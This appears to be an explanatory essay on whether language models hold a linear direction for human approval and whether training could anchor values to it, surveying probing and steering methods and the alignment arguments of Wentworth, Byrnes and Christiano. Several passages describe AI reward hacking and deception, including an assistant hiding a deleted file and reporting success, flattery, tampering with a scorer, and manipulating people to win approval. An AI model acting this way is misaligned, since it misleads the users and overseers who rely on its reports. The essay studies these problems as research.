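# Whether Language Models Represent Human Approval as a Direction That Training Could Use

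## What a direction for approval would be, and how one is looked for

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and researchers have found that many concepts people use, such as whether a review is favourable or whether a statement is true, correspond to particular directions in the space of those numbers. Approval, meaning a person's or group's favourable judgement of an act, answer or outcome, plausibly has a direction too, because human writing is full of praise and blame and a model must distinguish them to predict it well.

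Developers usually give models values by collecting many human judgements of answers and training the model to produce the kind that people preferred. If a model already represents what people approve of, training might use that representation instead of building one from scratch. This idea is called value anchoring. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* by Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025) uses the same name for an unrelated prompting technique, which tells a model to answer a questionnaire as a person who holds a given value.

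### Activations and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, has 32). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the arrangement as a shared channel, where each layer takes its input from the current vector and adds its output back in. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. Most research on approval and related concepts examines its activations, which are the values it takes for a given text at a given token and layer.

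Layers read from the stream and write to it by linear maps, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. There is therefore no reason to expect any single number in the stream, such as the 812th, to stand for anything. If the stream represents a concept in a simple way, the concept probably lies along a direction that mixes many of the numbers.

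Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give this thought its usual form. Each feature has a direction W, and the activation vector is a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

x = a₁W₁ + a₂W₂ + a₃W₃ + …

where each a is the strength of one feature. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. The same paper also shows a complication. Small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are almost, but not quite, perpendicular. The price is interference, because when one feature is strongly present, others look slightly present too. A direction for approval might therefore pick up a little of its neighbours even in a model that represents approval perfectly well.

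The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about every feature, since some models represent the days of the week as a circle, for instance, and it is nearly impossible to refute as a claim about only some features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the hypothesis becomes testable only when a researcher names the model, the layer, the feature and the dataset. One of the survey's cases shows how much the choice of feature can affect the result. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear read-outs of which squares held black and which held white stones were right only 62–75% of the time. When researchers asked for "my" stones and "your" stones instead, accuracy rose to 99%. The same could happen with approval. If researchers fail to find a direction for "people approve of this", that might mean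 only that their definition of the concept doesn't match the one the model represents, and success under one definition doesn't establish success under another.

### Ways of finding a direction

Suppose a researcher gathers texts in which people approve of something and texts in which they disapprove, runs all of them through a model, and records the activations at one layer. The simplest thing to do next is to subtract one average from the other:

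v = mean(positive) − mean(negative)

This is the difference of means. It involves no training and ignores how widely the activations scatter within each group.

A linear probe is a small classifier with the formula

score = w·x + b

where w·x, the dot product, multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The researcher fits w and b so that the score comes out high on approved texts and low on disapproved ones. Fitting takes the scatter into account, so w tends to turn away from any direction along which texts of the same group differ a lot from each other.

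The first principal component is the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Finding it requires no labels, but the researcher has to assume that this variation reflects the concept of interest. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so it doesn't indicate which end of the direction corresponds to more of the concept.

To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity,

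cos(v, w) = v·w / (|v| |w|)

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The measure has a trap in it. In a space of several thousand dimensions almost any two random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a cosine near zero is poor evidence that a model keeps two concepts apart.

To steer a model with a direction v, a researcher replaces x with x + c·v while the model runs and observes the effect on the output. The number c sets the strength of the steering.

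The direction found depends on the texts being compared. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that the pair "king" and "queen" could mark male versus female, words in k versus words in q, or neighbouring cards in a deck. Averaging over many varied pairs cancels out incidental differences like the first letter, but not a property that accompanies the concept in every pair. This is a problem for approval because things people approve of are often also pleasant, true and confidently put.

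### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations consist of only two numbers, and we have four answers, two that people approved of and two that they did not. Each of the table's last three columns shows the answers' scores along one candidate direction.

| Answer | Activation | Difference of means, v = (2, 3) | Probe, w = (−1, 2), b = −2 | Principal component, (2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
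| Approved A | (2, 3) | 13 | 2 | 7 |
| Approved B | (6, 5) | 27 | 2 | 17 |
| Disapproved C | (0, 0) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Disapproved D | (4, 2) | 14 | −2 | 10 |

The approved answers average (4, 4) and the disapproved ones (2, 1), so the difference of means, v, is (2, 3). It misranks one pair, putting D above A, because answers within each group vary along the direction (2, 1), which might be length or formality, and v points partly in that direction. The probe, w, is perpendicular to (2, 1) and separates the groups perfectly. The first principal component of the approved answers is (2, 1), up to length, and describes how approved answers differ from one another. The cosine between v and w is 4/(√13 × √5), or about 0.50, so they are about 60 degrees apart, though a researcher might report either one as "the approval direction" from the same four answers.

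Adding v, the difference of means, steers each disapproved answer to the position of an approved one. C moves to (2, 3), which is A, and D moves to (6, 5), which is B. Adding 0.8w to C instead gives (−0.8, 1.6). The probe scores this point at 2, the same as a real approved answer, but the point is far from both approved answers.

### How the methods compare in practice

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of these methods. It covers 500 concepts in two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and builds each direction from 144 example texts. It measures detection by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. Guessing would give 0.5. For steering, another language model grades the outputs from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The benchmark combines the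 three grades with a harmonic mean, so a low grade on any one of them sharply lowers the overall score.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The difference of means detects concepts slightly better than prompting a language model to say whether they are present, but it steers far worse than prompting the model to include them. Steering more strongly did not help, because Wu and colleagues found that for every steering method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

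High detection scores are also easy to achieve. On AxBench, a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. Many of AxBench's concepts are narrow and tied to particular words, which makes counting words more effective, but a detector of approval could also score well by relying on words like "excellent" and "awful".

Some more elaborate steering methods have since closed the gap with prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained interventions at every layer to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations, with a separate strength for each token. Their best version scored 0.871 on the smaller model, against 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger, against 1.075. The plain difference of means had scored 0.178 and 0.322. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports gains of 75–151% over the difference of means on AxBench, though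 prompting still scored higher than the new method.

These results suggest that weak steering from a difference-of-means vector for approval is thin evidence that the model lacks the concept, since a better method may steer it more strongly. But a method that adjusts its vectors until the desired behaviour appears may create a direction rather than find one, and anchoring needs a direction the model already had.

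### Reading a concept is not evidence of use

In AxBench, the linear probe is nearly the best method for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed a series of directions in three models, running from a probe-like direction, which corrects for scatter, to the plain difference of means. They compared how well each direction steered at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. Detection worked best near the probe end, with an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, against 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was.

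For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, which is closer to approval, the two steered the model about equally well.

A probe can also rely on information that the model computes but hardly uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained for the purpose, to split the model's activations into thousands of features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer was to them. The tops of the two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13–27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only on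 the probe's list flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

### Steering is not evidence of a single meaning

The same experiment also shows the limits of intervention. In one set of 800 statements, removing the shared features flipped 86 answers from True to False and only 4 from False to True, and the model became no more accurate. The features controlled which word the model produced, but someone who looked only at the flips might have concluded that they controlled honesty.

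*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a general argument. For a small push v, the model's output changes by roughly J·v, where J is a matrix that summarises how the later layers respond. If J·u = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then v and v + u produce the same output, so observing the output can't distinguish them. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the later layers depend only on −x₁ + 2x₂. Then pushing by (2, 3) has the same effect as pushing by (4, 4), because the two pushes differ by (2, 1), which doesn't change −x₁ + 2x₂.

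The algebra is sound for small pushes on one prompt. But J changes from prompt to prompt, so a vector that has no effect on the output in one context may have one in another, and varied tests narrow down the candidate vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their algebra. In one experiment, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had nearly the same effect on the output. They count the two as equivalent, but the vectors point in largely opposite directions, so probably neither had much effect.

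If steering a model with a vector makes its answers warmer and more complimentary, the vector might represent approval, cheerfulness, or agreement with the user. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that detecting a concept in new texts and also shifting the matching behaviour is a harder test for a direction than doing either alone. But a direction for cheerfulness could also pass this test wherever cheerfulness and approval occur together.

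### Five conditions

For an AI's values to rest on a direction, the direction would have to meet five conditions.

1. It has to be present. A linear read-out should separate what people approve of from what they disapprove of, on texts unlike those that produced it, and should do so better than counting words.

2. It has to affect behaviour. Adding or removing it should change what the model writes or chooses, and by clearly more than a random direction of the same size would.

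3. It has to be separable from pleasantness, truth and confidence, so that one can read or change approval without reading or changing those. Steering scores seldom cover this. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench checks for side effects only through instruction-following and fluency, so a model that became more approving and less truthful could still score well.

4. It has to keep its meaning across contexts: other topics, other languages, other speakers, other characters for the model to play. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) warns that directions can drift across layers and languages. A new model would also need the direction located afresh, or carried over. When Sadeghi and Becker carried directions between models by a linear map, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, while the difference of means kept anywhere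 from 44% to 93% of its steering effect.

5. It has to survive optimization. None of the methods above tests this, because each of them takes the model as it stands. Training that rewards a high score along the direction changes the very model in which researchers measured it, and it rewards any activation that scores well, including ones like (−0.8, 1.6) that resemble nothing people ever approved of.

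## The case for tying an AI's values to a concept it already has

Nobody has managed to write down what people value in a form that a machine could safely pursue. Value anchoring would avoid the need to, because the AI would learn the concept from people in the ordinary course of its training and developers would then tie its motivation to that concept. The argument has five premises:

1. A system that predicts human text well must model what people value.
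2. It stores that model compactly, for instance as a direction.
3. Researchers can find it.
4. They can attach the system's motivation to it.
5. The system then behaves as they intended, even in situations unlike any in its training.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued for the first two in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, published a plan in 2023 that covers the other three. Byrnes called the plan mediocre, meaning that it might work and was the best Byrnes had.

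### Prediction requires a model of what people value

Wentworth starts with an extreme case, a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, including the choices that express their values, so it would contain all the information about those values. But nobody could pick out the values by looking at the list of molecules. Wentworth therefore argues that a model learns human values almost automatically by learning to predict well, and that the hard part is locating them inside the model.

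This makes the premise easy to accept for a perfect predictor, but real models are imperfect and learn what helps them predict their training data. Modelling whatever people write when they praise and blame helps with that. Modelling what people would approve of after careful thought helps only to the extent that such thought appears in text. The two overlap a great deal, but an AI's values would ideally rest on what people would approve of after careful thought.

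### The concept is stored compactly

The molecular simulation also contains trees but has no simple representation of them. Trained neural networks do have one, in the form of a single neuron, or a direction in the space of a few neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth proposes that this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary of a thing that keeps only the information relevant far away from it. For example, the exact position of each cell in a tree makes no difference to someone across the field. A system with limited capacity can't represent all that detail, so it learns the summary.

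Wentworth argues that networks could form a neat summary of human values even if those values are a jumble of impulses that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. A tree's biology is also a jumble, and networks summarize trees anyway. "Human" is presumably a natural abstraction too, and people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. Wentworth put the chance that a broad class of predictive systems ends up with a simple embedding of human values at about 70%. Wentworth's largest doubt was whether the argument extends from objects to their properties, since a value is not an object like a tree.

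The reply shows that something with a messy origin can have a simple summary, but that summary may leave out what an AI would need. A natural abstraction omits detail that makes no difference at a distance, which is harmless for trees. To predict a stranger's behavior, it may be enough to know that people like praise, comfort and money and dislike pain. Finer distinctions, such as why a pleasant life built on a lie seems worse than a harder honest one, matter less often for prediction, but they might matter a great deal when a powerful system decides what to do with everyone's future.

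"Simple" also includes embeddings more complex than a single direction. Wentworth expected the embedding to be more complicated than one neuron, so the 70% is not an estimate of the chance that a linear probe would find it.

### Researchers can find it

Wentworth identified a conceptual obstacle, which is that nobody knows what type of thing human values are. They might be a ranking of outcomes, a set of rules, a habit of judging, or something without a name. Researchers who don't know which could find the model's representation of them and fail to recognise it. The Othello case is a small example of this problem, because read-outs of "mine" and "yours" did well where read-outs of "black" and "white" did badly.

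Byrnes's plan avoids this problem by choosing a concept that people have a phrase for. An AI that has encountered a lot of human language will have learned what people mean by "human flourishing", because otherwise it couldn't make sense of the phrase. So developers could show it videos and record which of its neurons become active when someone in them says the phrase.

But those neurons may instead represent "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'", or "a person saying them in a video". Byrnes accepts that the plan could fail this way and proposes more interpretability work to find out when the candidate neurons are active and what they connect to. For example, one could show the system a family thriving in a scene where nobody remarks on it, and a politician using the phrase in front of a ruined town. If the neurons respond more to the politician, they are the wrong ones. Collecting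 more videos of the original kind would not help, because the words would be present in all of them.

Byrnes adds that the system must treat the real world as real and videos as mere videos. Teaching it that might require some training in a robot body, which would take time that competing developers might not spend.

### Motivation can be attached to it

Byrnes wrote the plan for "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical system with human-level general intelligence that learns the way the human cortex does. Byrnes describes two relevant parts of such a system. One produces thoughts, including plans. The other, the value function, gives each thought a valence, and the system acts on thoughts with high valence.

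To make this intuitive, Byrnes imagines someone whose greatest hero announces that the moon is wonderful. The listener comes away with a strong positive feeling about the moon, which makes little sense, since the moon is neither an action nor a state of affairs that one could bring about. It changes behaviour all the same. As a rough model, the valence of a thought is a weighted sum of the valences of its parts:

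V(thought) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + …

The thought of a moon poster on the wall contains the concepts "moon", "poster" and "wall", so the poster becomes more attractive when the valence of "moon" rises. Moon trading cards and a career in spaceflight become more attractive for the same reason.

The plan does the same to an AI, in five steps:

1. Train the system until it has the concept "human flourishing" but can't yet undermine its developers.
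2. Find the neural activity that goes with the concept.
3. Check that the activity represents flourishing and not the words.
4. Edit the value function so that this activity receives a very high valence, and perhaps set all other valences to zero.
5. Let the system go on learning, so that useful means to flourishing acquire some valence of their own.

Byrnes included the last step because a system that cared only about flourishing might neglect to charge its batteries. A perfect planner would work out each time that charging serves flourishing, but a real one needs habits. These habits create a risk that the system will later reflect on its life and decide it prefers the means to the end. Byrnes answers that a means usually ends up with less valence than the end it serves, so flourishing should remain what the system values most, though it might not. The first step also has a weakness, because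 the gap between understanding the concept and being able to resist might be short or might not exist.

One problem with the weighted sum is that it would make a thought about a villain blowing up the moon attractive, because the thought contains the moon. Byrnes suspects that valence also responds to change, so that the moon's disappearance counts as bad, but leaves the details open. A direction in a language model has the same problem. If a high score means only that the text mentions approval, a passage about losing everyone's approval could also score high.

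The best-known objection to this premise is that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. A confidence trickster understands very well what the victim wants but doesn't care about it. This objection is much weaker against Byrnes's plan, which assumes that knowledge and motivation are separate and connects them by hand. *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* offers a more hopeful reply. People constantly simulate those around them in order to get along, and doing what we expect others to want often feels good even with strangers, so simulating others may already come with a weak drive to fulfil their preferences. If AIs are similar, systems that are better at modelling people would also be easier to align. But this is a claim about people, who evolved to live in groups, and even people can easily override the drive, as the trickster does.

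Another worry is that the system would edit itself to believe that people are flourishing when they aren't. Byrnes answers that the system would judge a plan to do this by its current valences, just as someone who loves the moon wouldn't tape a paper circle to the ceiling and decide that it is the moon. One critic of the plan replied that people often do this sort of thing, such as valuing harmony and settling for avoiding arguments. The disagreement is partly about whether the error arises later or is in the concept from the start. Byrnes's argument gives a reason to expect the system to keep a concept that was right to begin with, but a system whose concept of flourishing was always closer to "people smile" would keep that concept just as firmly.

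Language models, as people use them, have no separate value function to edit, and Byrnes warned that the plan probably has little bearing on systems built very differently. Applying it to language models means changing what they do through training, and Wentworth describes how ordinary training might do this unaided. Suppose developers train a predictive model on human judgements. These are only a proxy for what people value, so a model that fits them exactly learns the proxy, mistakes included. But the model already has a simple representation of human values. If the judgements are also noisy, using that representation as a stand-in for them may be the easiest way to score well.

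For this to work, the data must favour human values over other explanations but be too poor for the model to work out how people actually produced the labels. Wentworth warned that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. Assuming the simple embedding exists, Wentworth gave this path a 10–20% chance. Multiplying that by the 70% chance of the embedding gives 7–14%, in line with the post's overall estimate of about 10% in the short term and about half that in the long term. The main danger was that developers would try things and keep the systems that seemed to behave, and so select for the appearance of good behaviour.

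Wentworth thought the main obstacle to this path was identifying the embedding. If researchers could identify it, they could reward the model for a high score along that direction, much as developers now reward it for a high score from a reward model, rather than hope that training would find the embedding. Researchers disagree, however, about whether anyone should train on a model's internal signals.

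### The result generalizes as intended

Byrnes describes "human flourishing" as a loose bundle of associations. In ordinary life, people who flourish are healthy, free, fond of one another and recognisably human, but new technology could separate these traits. If some people wanted to alter their bodies and minds beyond recognition, "transhuman flourishing" might match the concept poorly, and the AI might try to stop them. As the AI learned more, its concept could also split into several. It would then have to decide which one it cared about, and the plan gives developers no control over that decision.

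Locking the concept in place isn't clearly an improvement. According to Byrnes, nobody can predict what an AI will come to want unless it has some fixed values, such as that torture is bad, but fixed values would keep it from taking part in moral progress and may turn out brittle when the world changes. Human societies face the same choice, so the problem is hardly unique to anchoring, but an AI might face it much faster and with more power.

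By the end of 2025, Byrnes had concluded in *My AGI safety research* (2025) that the 2023 plan had severe issues that might not be solvable. The main issue was that the plan conflicts with continuous learning, because developers install a desire once and the system keeps learning afterwards. Byrnes also disliked that the resulting agent would have a kind of motivation that no person or animal has ever had.

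*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* bears on both complaints because it sets a less demanding standard. An AI's motivations can be quite unlike ours as long as they produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. That is reasonable for a system with a narrow job, since its developers can test many of the inputs. It helps less with the systems Byrnes and Wentworth had in mind. Wentworth's long-term hope was that the first aligned AI would design aligned successors, and every successor would meet inputs its predecessors never had. Wentworth did see an advantage for anchoring here, since a system that truly pursues human values would try to pass them on intact, whereas one that merely tries to look good would build a successor better at looking good. But developers couldn't be sure which kind of system they had.

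### Flourishing or approval as the target

Byrnes chose flourishing partly because the alternatives seemed worse. "What humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer" is so abstract that an AI might match it mainly to philosophical essays. "I am being helpful and correctable" is hard to label, because the researcher would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and its behaviour looks the same when it is pretending. Flourishing is easier because the AI can observe it in people. It also has wide appeal as a goal. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026), a paper with authors at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, makes it the aim of AI.

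Approval is just as observable as flourishing and much easier to label. People express approval in words, ratings and choices, usually within minutes of the act, and developers already collect these judgements on a large scale. Flourishing takes years to show, and people disagree about what it consists of. Tying an AI to approval also gives people a say in what it does. An AI that is sure it knows what flourishing requires might impose it on people who object, while one tied to approval would have to take their objections into account.

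Its great disadvantage is that there are bad ways to win it. One can earn someone's approval by doing good work, but also by flattering them, hiding mistakes, or changing what they approve of. How serious this is depends on which of two things the AI does:

- It can choose the action that a person, as they are now, would rate highest if they understood it.
- It can choose the action that will lead the person to give the highest rating afterwards.

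Suppose an assistant has deleted a customer's file by mistake. The numbers here are invented.

| Action | How the customer, as they are now, would rate the plan | How the customer will rate the assistant afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Admit the mistake | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hide it and report success | 0.1 | 0.9 |

An assistant that acts as the customer would approve admits the mistake. One that seeks to cause approval hides it.

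In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) follows the researcher Abram Demski in relating this to an older problem. An agent that maximizes the output of a scoring function has a reason to tamper with the function. That reason disappears if the agent judges its plans with the current function, because the plan to tamper gets a low score. The same solution applies when the agent could manipulate a person instead of tampering with a function. The person, as they are now, judges the plan to manipulate them.

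### The favourable case: approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building AIs on the first pattern. An agent, Arthur, estimates how a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't actually rate anything, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. The imagined Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and hours to spend on each decision.

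Christiano mainly argues that mistakes do less harm in an approval-directed AI than in one with a fixed goal. If developers give an AI a slightly wrong goal, it has a reason to hide the error and resist correction. If they instead base approval on an overseer who is tired and rates carelessly, the AI does careless work, and someone notices. Developers also don't have to settle every question in advance, since the AI handles a new situation by working out what the overseer would approve of there. Such an AI defers to people almost automatically. Christiano's *Abstract approval-direction* gives the example of an agent that considers taking its user's brain apart to learn what the user wants. The agent needs very little understanding of people to predict that the user would disapprove.

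Ratings need to reflect how good or bad each action is, not only which is best, as another of Christiano's examples shows. Arthur is about to drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour. A direction that represents approval would also need to reflect how good or bad an action is. Probes usually learn from two labels, approved and disapproved, and a probe that measures only the probability of approval would lead Arthur to drive over the bridge.

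IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects several versions of the complaint that Arthur still picks whichever action maximizes a score, and so might turn out to be the kind of goal-directed agent the proposal was meant to avoid. A wide enough search will turn up an action that scores well only because Hugh misjudges it. Christiano answered that Arthur's internal steps should be approval-directed too. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions he would misjudge, so Arthur wouldn't conduct one. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone can build an intelligent agent like that without goals arising at some lower level.

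Byrnes's 2026 essay raises two more difficulties, both from Demski. A person considers several plans a second on an ordinary day, so no human could inspect all of an AI's plans. A learned substitute has to do it, and it may diverge from the person it stands for. The substitute is also limited to that person's knowledge, so if the AI has a promising idea in a science that doesn't exist yet, an imitation of today's overseer can't evaluate it.

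A direction for approval would be one such substitute. The model could use it to score plans quickly enough to check every one, and because the score would draw on everything the model has learned, it might work even for ideas the overseer couldn't follow. But for those ideas, the score would no longer be an estimate of what the overseer would say, and nobody could check it against the overseer's answer.

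### The unfavourable case: wanting to be liked

Human behaviour provides some evidence that the favourable pattern is possible. In Byrnes's example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise but doesn't want to lie to get it, because as soon as Alex thinks of lying, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled. Byrnes attributes this reaction to a hypothesized innate drive called "Approval Reward". *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the drive as strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, so that each feels good if the other seems to.

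But the same drive makes people crave status. Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes what this drive might do in an AI. A system that wants people to be pleased with its answer now will tell them what they want to hear, and one that wants them to be pleased in the long run has a reason to take control and alter their minds until they adore it. People may keep to honest methods partly because they might get caught using dishonest ones. Byrnes, who is unusually scrupulous about honesty, reports imagining being found out and ashamed when tempted to lie. An AI far more capable than anyone around it could tell lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would lack this restraint.

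Byrnes also argues the other side, concluding that some approval-based motives survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only under the right conditions. People act to be worthy of Jesus or a cartoon character, neither of whom they could hope to manipulate. Byrnes decides on reflection that his own scruples have more to do with pride in being honest than with fear of exposure. He would also keep approval as a motive, because an AI moved only by sympathy might drug everyone into bliss, and Approval Reward makes people respect each other's wishes.

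Those conditions are hard to arrange with training data. Byrnes points out that only some of the occasions on which Hugh approved of what an AI did involve honesty, but all of them involve Hugh expressing approval. The expression is therefore easier to learn.

A researcher who looks for an approval direction meets the same problem. Texts in which people approve of something usually contain their thanks or praise, so the direction may come to represent "someone is expressing approval here". This is harder to detect than the confusion between flourishing and the words "human flourishing", since saying "well done" is a large part of approving. Texts in which an honest admission meets with anger, or a lie earns warm thanks, would help distinguish approval from its expression. A direction for what people would approve of if they understood it should score the admission higher. The score could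 serve as the judgement of an imagined Hugh if researchers take it from the model's activations while it considers a plan, but if they take it while the model reads the user's reply, it rewards whatever made the user happy.

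## Telling approval apart from pleasantness, moral judgement and preference

People usually approve of what pleases them, so a direction that tracks pleasantness can look like one that tracks approval except in cases where the two differ. An assistant trained on the pleasantness direction would flatter its users and withhold bad news. A researcher could also mistake moral judgement or the model's own preferences for approval, because both are closely related to it.

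### Who judges what

| Notion | Who judges | What they judge | Typical question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valence | The person who has an experience, or imagines it | An experience, event or word | How pleasant is it? |
| Approval | A particular person or group | An act, answer or outcome | Do they think well of it? |
| Moral judgement | Anyone, by a standard they apply to others too | An act or a character | Was it right? |
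| The model's preference | No person; the model chooses | The options in front of it | Which does it pick? |

Valence here means pleasantness. Byrnes's plan used the word for a different property, whatever makes a system act on a thought. People act on the thought of getting out of a warm bed, for example, even though doing so is unpleasant.

Readers may approve of a newspaper article that its subject hates, so the claim "people approve of this" is incomplete unless we specify which people.

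Moral judgement differs from approval in that someone who calls an act wrong usually means that others shouldn't do it either, whereas a diner can approve of the soup without expecting anything of anyone else. Much approval has no moral content, such as a user's approval of a program that runs or a summary that leaves nothing out. Approval and moral judgement can also conflict, as when a gang approves of a member who lies to protect it.

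A model's preference is a pattern in what it chooses, and doesn't imply that the model has feelings. A model that reliably picks writing a poem over sorting a spreadsheet prefers writing the poem, regardless of which task people approve of. Training on human ratings pushes models to choose what people approve of, so after this training, a direction that predicts the model's choices may look very much like a direction for approval.

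Approval also changes with time and knowledge. Momentary approval is the judgement a person gives when something happens, based on what they know at the time. Approval after reflection is the judgement they would give after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter over. Users' ratings mostly record momentary approval, whereas Christiano's imagined overseer would supply approval after reflection. A person may not have just one reflective judgement, since hearing the same arguments in a different order might lead them to a different verdict.

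Byrnes's *Valence & Normativity* connects what people call their values to their thoughts about themselves. It distinguishes ego-syntonic tendencies, which fit a person's picture of who they want to be, from ego-dystonic ones, which the person would rather not have. For example, a smoker can want a cigarette and also wish not to want it, but a record of their purchases shows only the first desire.

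### Five hard cases

The answers below are the likely ones, and the judge in each row is the person on the receiving end.

| Case | Judge | Pleasant? | Approves at the time? | Approves after reflection? | Morally right? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Painful vaccination | The child | No | No | Yes, as an adult | Yes |
| Flattery | The person flattered | Yes | Yes | No, on learning it was insincere | No |
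| Unwelcome true diagnosis | The patient | No | Often not | Usually | Yes |
| Cruel joke that gets a laugh | The audience | Yes | Yes | Some don't | No |
| Just punishment | The offender | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |

In all five cases, momentary approval matches pleasantness, while approval after reflection leans towards the moral verdict. A researcher who collected quick ratings from the people affected would therefore have trouble telling approval from pleasantness, even with cases as awkward as these.

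Changing who judges an event separates immediate approval from pleasantness. A parent approves of a child's vaccination on the spot while hating the crying. The victim of a crime may approve of the punishment as soon as the court announces it, and the target of a joke disapproves while everyone else is laughing. Separating approval after reflection from moral judgement requires morally neutral examples, such as a well-organised spreadsheet, which people still approve of however long they think about it.

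The model's preference has no column because the cases don't determine it. One model might choose to flatter and another to give the diagnosis, depending on how their developers trained them.

### How English marks the difference

A model learns these notions from text, so it matters whether text distinguishes them. In *Attitude*, Martin and White (2005) sort English evaluative words into three categories. Affect covers words for emotion, as in "the captain was sad" or "the captain wept". Judgement covers words for evaluating people and their behaviour, such as "honest", "cruel" and "clever". Appreciation covers words for evaluating things, as in "a lucid explanation" or "a tedious film".

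They divide judgement further into social sanction, which concerns how truthful and ethical someone is, and social esteem, which concerns how unusual, capable or resolute someone is. They suggest that a person may need a therapist after too much negative esteem, and a lawyer after too much negative sanction.

Affect corresponds roughly to valence, and social sanction to moral judgement. Approval has no category of its own, since people who approve of an answer may appreciate it as clear, esteem its writer as clever, or praise the writer's honesty. Praise for honesty also involves truth, which is a separate difficulty.

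Su and Hunston (2019), in *Language patterns and ATTITUDE revisited*, found that adjectives of affect, judgement and appreciation differ in the grammatical constructions they take, which supports the division. For instance, English speakers say "I am happy that a friend came" and "it was cruel of him to laugh", but not "I am cruel that a friend came" or "it was happy of him to laugh".

However, the most common words of praise and blame blur the distinction. Martin and White list "good" and "bad" both as ethical words, with "moral" and "evil", and as reactions to things, with "lovely" and "nasty". They also point out that "slow" usually criticises someone's ability but is a compliment in "the slow food movement". So text contains the evidence a model needs to tell these notions apart, but mostly in whole sentences. A researcher who builds a direction from single words like "good" will probably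 mix the notions together.

### What confounded examples do to a direction

As a made-up example, suppose a model represents approval and pleasantness separately. Its activations consist of two numbers. Approval adds 1 to the first, and pleasantness adds 2 to the second. A researcher collects 100 texts that people approve of and 100 that they disapprove of, without checking how pleasant the texts are.

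| Type of text | Example | Number | Activation | Score along v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approved, pleasant | Deserved praise | 90 | (1, 2) | 4.2 |
| Approved, unpleasant | True diagnosis | 10 | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Disapproved, pleasant | Flattery | 10 | (0, 2) | 3.2 |
| Disapproved, unpleasant | Insult | 90 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The approved texts average (1, 1.8) and the disapproved ones (0, 0.2), so the difference of means is v = (1, 1.6). In general,

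v = a + (share of approved texts that are pleasant − share of disapproved texts that are pleasant) × p

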